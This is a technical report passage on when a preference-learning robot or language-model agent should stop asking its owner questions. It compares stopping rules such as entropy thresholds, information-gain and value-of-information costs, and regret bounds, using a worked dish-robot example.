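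Perrault and Boutilier also measure performance by payoff. Their system maximises the user's expected reward minus the costs of its questions. It puts comfort on the same scale as her bills by asking for amounts of money, such as how much she would need to save on electricity to accept a room one degree warmer for an hour.

Measuring the burden of questions in payoff units still leaves some guesswork. A minute of answering questions may bother the person answering more than a minute of waiting for dinner, and more on a busy evening than on a quiet one. But she can understand a question about how she would trade one for the other and correct the robot if it has her wrong, whereas few people could say how many bits a minute of their evening is worth.

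### Tired answers that look like preferences

A learner that assumes constant accuracy will misinterpret a tired person's answers. Suppose the owner wants speed and the robot assumes her answers are 90% accurate. She picks the fast clip twice while she is fresh, which makes the robot 98.8% confident that she wants speed. Then her accuracy drops to 60%, and she picks the slow clip three times in a row, which will happen about 6% of the time. If the robot still assumes 90% accuracy, each "slow" divides the odds in favour of speed by 9, and it ends up 90% confident that she wants it to go slowly. With the correct accuracy, each "slow" would divide the odds by only 1.5, and the robot would still be 96% confident that she wants speed.

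When the robot is also learning how much each feature matters, it can mistake tiredness for indifference. Suppose speed and distance from the child matter equally to her, with a reward gap of 2.2 in each pair of clips. The robot asks about speed early, when she is 90% accurate, and about distance late, when she is 63% accurate. After many such answers, if it assumes a constant scale, it would estimate gaps of 2.2 and 0.5 and conclude that speed matters about four times as much to her as distance from the child.

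Survey researchers largely avoid this error by shuffling the questions, so that fatigue affects every topic equally. In the Dutch survey, correcting for the falling scale lowered the estimated value of an hour's travel time only slightly, from 11.60 guilders to between 11.24 and 11.56. Hess and colleagues also found that such corrections made little or no difference to what people seemed willing to pay. Bradley and Daly warn that their result might have differed if everyone had received the same questions in the same order.

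An active learner loses much of this protection because it orders its questions by how useful they seem. The dish robot would ask every owner about speed first whenever that question scored highest. Mixing the topics within a session would help, though switching between them would take some effort.

The robot could also repeat an early question near the end to see whether her accuracy has dropped. Her two answers should agree 82% of the time if she stays 90% accurate, and 60% of the time if she drops to 63%. The robot would need about 24 repeats to tell these cases apart with odds of 20 to 1, which is more questions than most owners would want to answer in total. The manufacturer would therefore have to estimate the decline from many owners and build it into the robot's answer model, although any particular owner may tire sooner or later than the average.

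## Rules for when to stop asking

The dish robot's owner won't answer questions all evening, so the robot needs a rule for when to stop asking. Designers can choose from at least six kinds of rule, which need different inputs and fail in different ways.

| Rule | What the designer supplies | When the robot stops | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | A number of questions | After that many answers | It ignores what the answers were |
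| Entropy or confidence threshold | A target level of certainty | When its beliefs reach the target | The target may be out of reach, or the prior alone may meet it |
| Information gain minus cost | A cost per question, in bits | When no question's gain covers its cost | It counts irrelevant bits and can stop too early |
| Value of information minus cost | Payoffs, and costs in the same units | When no question's value covers its cost | It misses questions that only help in combination |
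| Bound on regret | Payoffs, a tolerable loss and a confidence level | When its loss is probably tolerable | It relies on the prior, and the target may be out of reach |
| Planning several questions ahead | Payoffs, costs and a planning depth | When no plan covers its cost | It takes a lot of computation and misses anything beyond its depth |

### Fixed budgets

Suppose the designer allows three speed questions and the robot goes by the majority. Since each answer is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. The first two answers agree 82% of the time, and when they do, the third can't change the majority. A robot that skips the third question in those cases makes the same decisions with 2.18 questions on average.

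A limit on the number of questions is still useful alongside another stopping rule, because people tire and a faulty calculation could otherwise keep the robot asking indefinitely.

### Thresholds on certainty

Under an entropy threshold, the robot stops asking once its uncertainty falls below a target. If the target is 0.5 bits, the robot keeps asking about speed, because the owner's answers never reduce the one bit of uncertainty about the child and the total stays above 1 bit.

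A confidence threshold can fail in the same way. If the robot may stop only when one hypothesis is 95% probable, it will never stop, because the two hypotheses under which the owner wants speed are equally probable, so neither can exceed 50%. EC² would also keep asking questions forever if it waited until no edges remained, because no question in the library cuts the edge between those two hypotheses.

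A different prior can let the robot reach its uncertainty target without learning anything more. If the manufacturer assumes that 99% of owners mind about the child, that preference adds only 0.08 bits of uncertainty. Two "fast" answers then reduce the total to 0.18 bits and the robot stops, although nobody has asked the owner about the child.

It is better to apply the threshold only to the uncertainty about which answer-equivalence class is true. A target of 0.1 bits would then stop the robot after two "fast" answers, when 0.095 bits are left. Larian, Belsare and colleagues, in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, use a related measure of confidence:

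confidence = (H_max − H) ÷ (H_max − H_min)

H is the current entropy, H_max is the highest possible entropy, and H_min is the lowest, estimated from calibration experiments. With H_min at 1 bit, the dish robot's confidence would be 0.91 after two "fast" answers and 0.99 after three. If the designer wrongly set H_min to 0, the robot's confidence could never exceed 0.5.

Even a reachable threshold doesn't account for the stakes. Being 90% sure about speed may be enough if the robot will carry dishes for one dinner, but not if it will carry them for years. Similarly, in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that decide for themselves when to offer help, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain that a fixed threshold on the probability that someone needs help is not optimal in general. The right response also depends on how good the help would be and how risky it is to act.

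### Information gain minus cost

Bıyık and colleagues score each question by its information gain minus its cost, and the robot stops asking when even the best question has a negative score. Suppose every question has a cost of 0.05 bits and the owner keeps answering "fast".

| Answers so far | Gain of the next speed question (bits) | Gain minus cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.531 | 0.481 |
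| One "fast" | 0.211 | 0.161 |
| Two "fast" | 0.030 | −0.020 |

The robot stops after two agreeing answers. If the second answer had been "slow", the gain would have returned to 0.531 bits and the robot would have continued. The rule works despite the bit of uncertainty about the child because it depends on how much the next answer should reduce uncertainty, not on how much uncertainty is left. For the same reason, stopping doesn't mean that the robot knows enough to act well.

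#### The theorem and its proof

Bıyık and colleagues aim to maximise the total information gained minus the total cost. They state as a theorem that the robot should stop if and only if the best gain minus cost is negative.

One direction is simple. If a question's gain at least covers its cost, the robot can ask it and then stop, which on average is no worse than stopping now. The other direction says that when no single question covers its cost, no longer series of questions does either. The proof runs as follows:

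1. Take any series of further questions. Its total gain is the gain of the first question, plus the gain of the second given the first answer, and so on.
2. Information gain has diminishing returns on average, so each question adds at most what it would add if the robot asked it now.
3. If the robot asked any of these questions now, its gain minus cost would be no higher than that of the best question, which is negative.
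4. A series of n questions therefore nets at most n times that negative number.

For example, after two "fast" answers, two more speed questions would gain at most 2 × 0.030 = 0.060 bits and cost 0.10.

#### A gap in the proof

The proof covers only series of questions that the robot fixes in advance. In practice, the robot hears each answer before deciding whether to ask again and what to ask. Diminishing returns hold on average for a question that the robot will ask regardless of the earlier answers, but they need not hold for one that it asks only after answers that make it useful.

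The dish robot is a counterexample. (This example and the next are original to this report.) Suppose after two "fast" answers it ignores the rule and keeps asking until one clip leads the other by three picks. Whichever clip leads, the uncertainty about speed falls from 0.095 bits to 0.015, a gain of 0.080 bits. Usually one more answer is enough, and the average is 1.30 questions, which carry a total penalty of 0.065 bits. The plan therefore has a net gain of 0.015 bits, although according to the theorem the robot should already have stopped.

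That loss is tiny, but the error can be larger when the robot can use one answer to decide how to ask the next question. Suppose the owner can judge either films or diagrams, but not both. She always picks the speed she prefers in the format she can judge, and picks at random in the other. The robot considers the two formats equally likely to suit her, and the two speeds equally likely to be her preference. It can also ask which format suits her, and her answer is right 90% of the time. Each question carries a penalty of 0.6 bits.

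| Plan | Gain (bits) | Cost (bits) | Net (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two films | 0.500 | 0.6 | −0.100 |
| Ask which format suits her | 0.531 | 0.6 | −0.069 |
| Ask which format, then compare films whatever she says | 1.031 | 1.2 | −0.169 |
| Ask which format, then compare in the format she names | 1.431 | 1.2 | +0.231 |

No single question provides enough information to justify asking it, so the robot stops under the rule. The proof covers series such as asking about the format and then comparing films regardless of her answer, and that series doesn't provide enough information either. But if the robot uses her answer to choose the format, the comparison provides 0.9 bits instead of 0.5, which is enough to justify the whole plan.

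The rule still fails if it counts only information about the speed she wants and leaves out information about formats. A comparison asked now yields 0.19 bits about speed, while a comparison in the format she names yields 0.71. If each question carries a penalty of 0.3 bits, the rule again stops the robot at once, although the two questions together would yield 0.71 bits for a total penalty of 0.6.

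The proof would need adaptive submodularity, a stronger form of diminishing returns that information gain lacks. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) introduces this property for plans that respond to earlier results, and proves that when a problem has it, a greedy program is competitive with the best plan. The property would also make the stopping theorem hold, because if no answer could ever raise a question's gain, a question that isn't worth asking now would never become worth asking. In the example, though, the answer "films" raises the gain of comparing films from 0.5 to 0.9 bits.

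The theorem still holds in one direction. By its own measure, the rule never makes the robot ask a question it shouldn't, but it may stop the robot too early. The robot can often check whether stopping was right. No plan can gain more from the library than the uncertainty about the class, so the robot is right to stop if that uncertainty is less than the lowest question cost. At a cost of 0.05 bits per question, the dish robot fails this check after two "fast" answers, when 0.095 bits of uncertainty remain, and passes it after three, when 0.015 remain.

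#### Simulated tests of the rule

Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule on their four simulated tasks, with a cost that favours questions that are easy to interpret:

c(Q) = ε − (largest feature difference − second-largest feature difference)

If two motions differ by 3 in speed and by 1 in clearance, the question has a cost of ε − 2. If they differ by 3 in both, the cost is ε. The robot therefore favors pairs that differ mainly in one feature.

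To choose ε, they simulated 100 users and found when learning levelled off for each, meaning that the accuracy of the learned weights stayed within a range of 0.02 for three questions in a row. They recorded the ε that would have stopped the robot at that point, averaged these values and tested the average on 100 new simulated users. On all four tasks, the robot stopped close to the point where the total gain minus cost was highest. The results were similar when every question cost the same.

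This is weak evidence that the rule stops at a good time for the person. The tests score the rule by the same total it is meant to maximise, and choosing ε this way requires the users' true weights, which only a simulation can provide. In the studies with people, each participant answered a fixed number of questions, so those studies didn't test the stopping rule.

### Value of information minus cost

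Under the equivalent rule for payoffs, the robot keeps asking while some question's value of information exceeds its cost. This rule doesn't count bits that don't matter to the decision, but it can make the robot stop too early. After one "fast" answer, the next speed question has a value of 0 because even a "slow" answer would only produce a tie, so the robot stops if the question has any positive cost.

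Now suppose the robot may ask up to two more questions, and asks the second only if the answer to the first is "slow".

| Further answers | Probability | Speed it chooses | Expected payoff from speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" | 82% | Fast | 9.88 |
| "Slow", then "fast" | 9% | Fast | 9 |
| "Slow", then "slow" | 9% | Slow | 9 |

The plan raises the average reward from 9 to 9.72, as much as always asking both questions would, but requires only 1.18 questions on average. It is therefore worthwhile if each question reduces the reward by less than 0.61.

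The more confident the robot is, the further ahead it has to look. After two "fast" answers, it would take three "slow" answers in a row to change the decision, so the calculated value of asking is 0 even if the robot looks two questions ahead. If it looks three questions ahead, it finds a plan worth 0.08 that takes 1.13 questions on average.

A one-step value of 0 therefore doesn't prove that asking is useless. For the child, though, the value is 0 no matter how far ahead the robot looks, because no answers from the library can change its route.

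#### A ceiling on what the library can add

The robot can distinguish these two cases without planning any questions. It calculates how much its payoff would rise if it learned the true class for certain:

ceiling = Σ P(class) × max E(payoff | class) − max E(payoff)

No plan that uses only questions from the library can be worth more than this ceiling. For the dish robot, the ceiling is what it could still gain by learning her preferred speed, which is 1 after one "fast" answer and 0.12 after two. The robot can safely stop once the ceiling is below the smallest penalty for asking a question.

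If the ceiling is higher, the robot has to look ahead, which quickly takes a lot of computation. With 100 possible questions and two answers to each, the next three questions and answers can unfold in 200³, or 8 million, ways. Planning is much easier when the only useful option is repeating the same question, because then the robot only needs to track how many more times it has received one answer than the other.

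Tang and colleagues include later decisions in the value of asking a question. For each possible answer, they count both the question's immediate effect and the value of the best course of action afterward, which may include more questions. They treat the one-step formula as an approximation of this value.

They also point out that an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the assistant's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of any later action. Permission needs separate treatment because they don't let a high expected payoff make up for missing consent. If an action needs the owner's permission, asking for it can be worthwhile even when the assistant is fairly sure what the owner will say.

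### A language-model agent that weighs each question

Dong and colleagues apply the one-step rule to language models in *Value of Information*, published in January 2026. At each turn, their agent does the following:

1. The language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. For each candidate question, it predicts how likely each answer is.
3. The program adds each possible answer to the conversation in turn and has the model estimate the probabilities again.
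4. The program works out how much the expected payoff of the best action would rise on average, and subtracts the cost of the question.
5. If the best result is positive, the agent asks that question. Otherwise it acts. It also acts once it has asked a maximum number of questions.

Here the model updates its estimates using its own judgment instead of Bayes' rule. Even after an answer that every hypothesis predicts equally well, it might change them just because the conversation has grown longer, and the program would count that change as information.

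They tested the agent on four tasks with two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- In a guessing game, it had to identify one of 100 animals for 1 point.
- In a medical version of the game, it had to identify one of 15 diseases for 10 points, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients.
- In a flight task, it saw a user's choices in five earlier rounds and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer.
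- In an online shop, it had to buy the right product after the researchers had removed details from the request, leaving something like "buy a t-shirt".

The alternatives were to act at once, to ask a fixed number of questions, to follow an instruction to ask when needed, or to ask until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The agent matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though Dong and colleagues had tuned the number of questions and the confidence threshold for each condition. In one comparison with the same penalty per question, the agent kept asking about a disease for several rounds after the confidence threshold would have stopped it, because correctly diagnosing a disease was worth much more than correctly identifying an animal.

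Gemini's combined results on the two guessing games show where the agent falls short. The scores include a penalty for asking questions.

| Cost per question | Agent's score | Best alternative's score | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Confidence threshold of 0.5 |
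| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | No questions |

At the highest cost, the agent did worse than if it had asked nothing. If its probabilities were correct, this wouldn't happen on average, because the agent asks only when it expects the benefit to exceed the cost. The most likely explanation is that it overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found the models' probabilities reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for diseases.

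The method is called parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune, but a designer still has to set the payoffs and the penalty for asking a question. In the experiments, that penalty stays the same however many questions the user has already answered. The candidate questions were also supplied in advance. If the list lacked the one question that mattered, as the dish robot's library does, the agent would find nothing worth asking and act.

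### Asking in the middle of a task

A robot can start work before it has asked all its questions. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), the robot decides at every step of a task whether to ask which of two next actions the person prefers. It asks only if the best question's value of information exceeds a threshold c. Otherwise it acts and decides again at the next step, so a question about a sleeping child could wait until there is a child in the room. Tang and colleagues likewise count the chance to ask later as part of the value of not asking.

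Myers and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the robot will ask nothing more during the task. It is also too optimistic, because it averages the values of plans made for different possible goals, as though the robot would soon find out which goal was right. They argue that the two errors may partly cancel, because the calculation is most optimistic when the robot will later have good reason to ask.

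In a driving simulation, the robot asked fewer questions and scored higher than one that asked at random and one that asked whenever it was uncertain. The researchers chose c to produce the number of questions they wanted, so it serves more to control that number than to measure the burden on the person. The robot still asks when an answer is worth most.

### Stopping when the likely loss is small

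The robot can check whether its current plan is already good enough, instead of estimating the value of the next question. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Trinh, Chen and Brown, develops this idea for robots that learn from demonstrations. The robot stops when it is confident that its plan has low regret compared with the best plan, or that the plan improves on a baseline by a chosen percentage. It bases this confidence on a value-at-risk bound, a level of loss that the plan has only a small, chosen probability of exceeding. In a user study, robots reached the performance users wanted without needing perfect demonstrations or too many of them.

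Larian and colleagues extend the regret test to comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. They measure regret as a share of the difference between the best plan and a random one:

regret share = (payoff of best plan − payoff of robot's plan) ÷ (payoff of best plan − payoff of random plan)

The robot stops when the probability that this share is at most ε reaches a confidence level α.

After getting its first "fast" answer, the dish robot plans to go fast and take the detour. If the owner wants speed and minds about the child, this plan is the best. If she wants speed but doesn't mind, it loses 2 points, a third of the difference between the best plan's score of 10 and a random plan's score of 4. If she wants the robot to go slowly, it loses at least 10 points.

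| Tolerable loss | Chance of staying within it after one "fast" | After two | After many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 90% | 98.8% | Approaches 100% |
| 1 point | 45% | 49.4% | Approaches 50% |

At 95% confidence, a robot allowed to lose 2 points stops after two "fast" answers, but one allowed to lose only 1 point never stops. A regret target can be out of reach, just as an entropy target can, but when it is, the designer learns that the remaining uncertainty could lead to a larger loss for the owner than the designer is willing to accept.

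The baseline test can hide that problem. Suppose the baseline plan is to go slowly and take the detour. If the owner wants speed, the robot's plan is 10 points better whether or not she minds about the child, because both plans take the detour. The robot would pass this test after two "fast" answers, with no sign that it still didn't know whether she minds about the child.

Both tests also depend on the prior. If the manufacturer assumes that only 1% of owners mind, the robot takes the direct route, and after two "fast" answers it is 97.8% sure that its plan is the best one. At a confidence level of 95%, it therefore stops asking and goes past the child. The size of the losses beyond the bound does not affect the bound, so the robot would stop at the same point if the mistake were a thousand times worse.

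#### Regret compared with entropy

Larian and colleagues compared the regret test with an entropy-based one in a small simulated grid world, averaging over 20 runs. The robot did not choose what feedback it received, so the results cover when to stop but not which questions to ask. They scored each test by F1, which penalises both stopping too early and failing to stop, and is 1 for a perfect test.

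The regret test scored higher than the entropy test for all four kinds of feedback. The robot often found a good plan while it was still very uncertain about the rewards, so an entropy test would have kept it waiting for feedback it didn't need. The bound on regret fell almost to zero after four demonstrations. With up to 40 comparisons, the bound fell at first but levelled off above zero, so a strict target would have kept the robot waiting for more feedback.

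Emergency stops were the exception, because a simple test that waits for the robot's plan to stop changing did better than the regret test. But the scores were 0.07 and 0.05, so neither test was useful. A plan can also stop changing because the feedback provides no more information, which is why the dish robot's route never changes.

### A procedure for stopping

The sound parts of these rules combine into one procedure. Suppose the dish robot will make ten deliveries. As before, its owner loses 2.5 points by answering a 15-second question, which is 0.25 points per delivery.

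1. Sort the hypotheses into answer-equivalence classes and look for classes whose members call for different actions. For the dish robot, the best route differs within both classes, so the library can help with speed but not with the child. If a gain looks suspiciously low, rule out other causes, such as a sample that is too small.

2. If some question's value exceeds its cost, ask the one with the largest surplus, update the beliefs and repeat this step. The first speed question is worth 4 points per delivery and costs 0.25, so the robot asks it.

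3. If no question covers its cost, compare the ceiling with the cost of the cheapest question. If the ceiling is lower, the library has nothing more to offer. If it is higher, look several questions ahead. After one "fast" answer the ceiling is 1, and the plan with up to two more questions is worth 0.72 and costs 0.30, so the robot asks again. After a second "fast", the ceiling is 0.12, which is less than 0.25, so it stops asking about speed.

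4. Work out what a new kind of question would be worth. The robot could ask about an imagined scene with a sleeping child and then, only if she picks the direct route, about a different scene. If her answers are independent and 90% accurate, this plan is worth 7.7 points over ten deliveries. It takes 1.5 questions on average, which cost her 3.75 points. The new clips are therefore worth making if they cost less than about 4 points per owner. For a single dinner, the plan would be worth only 0.77 points and the robot shouldn't ask.

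5. When no old or new question is worth its cost, stop and act, using expected payoff to choose between classes and minimax regret within a class. The dish robot goes fast and takes the detour.

6. Record what stayed unresolved, which assumption filled the gap and what would reopen the question. The dish robot's record might read: "Speed: fast, 98.8% probable after two answers. Passing close to the child: never asked. The 50% probability is the manufacturer's assumption. Detour by default. Ask when clips with a child become available."
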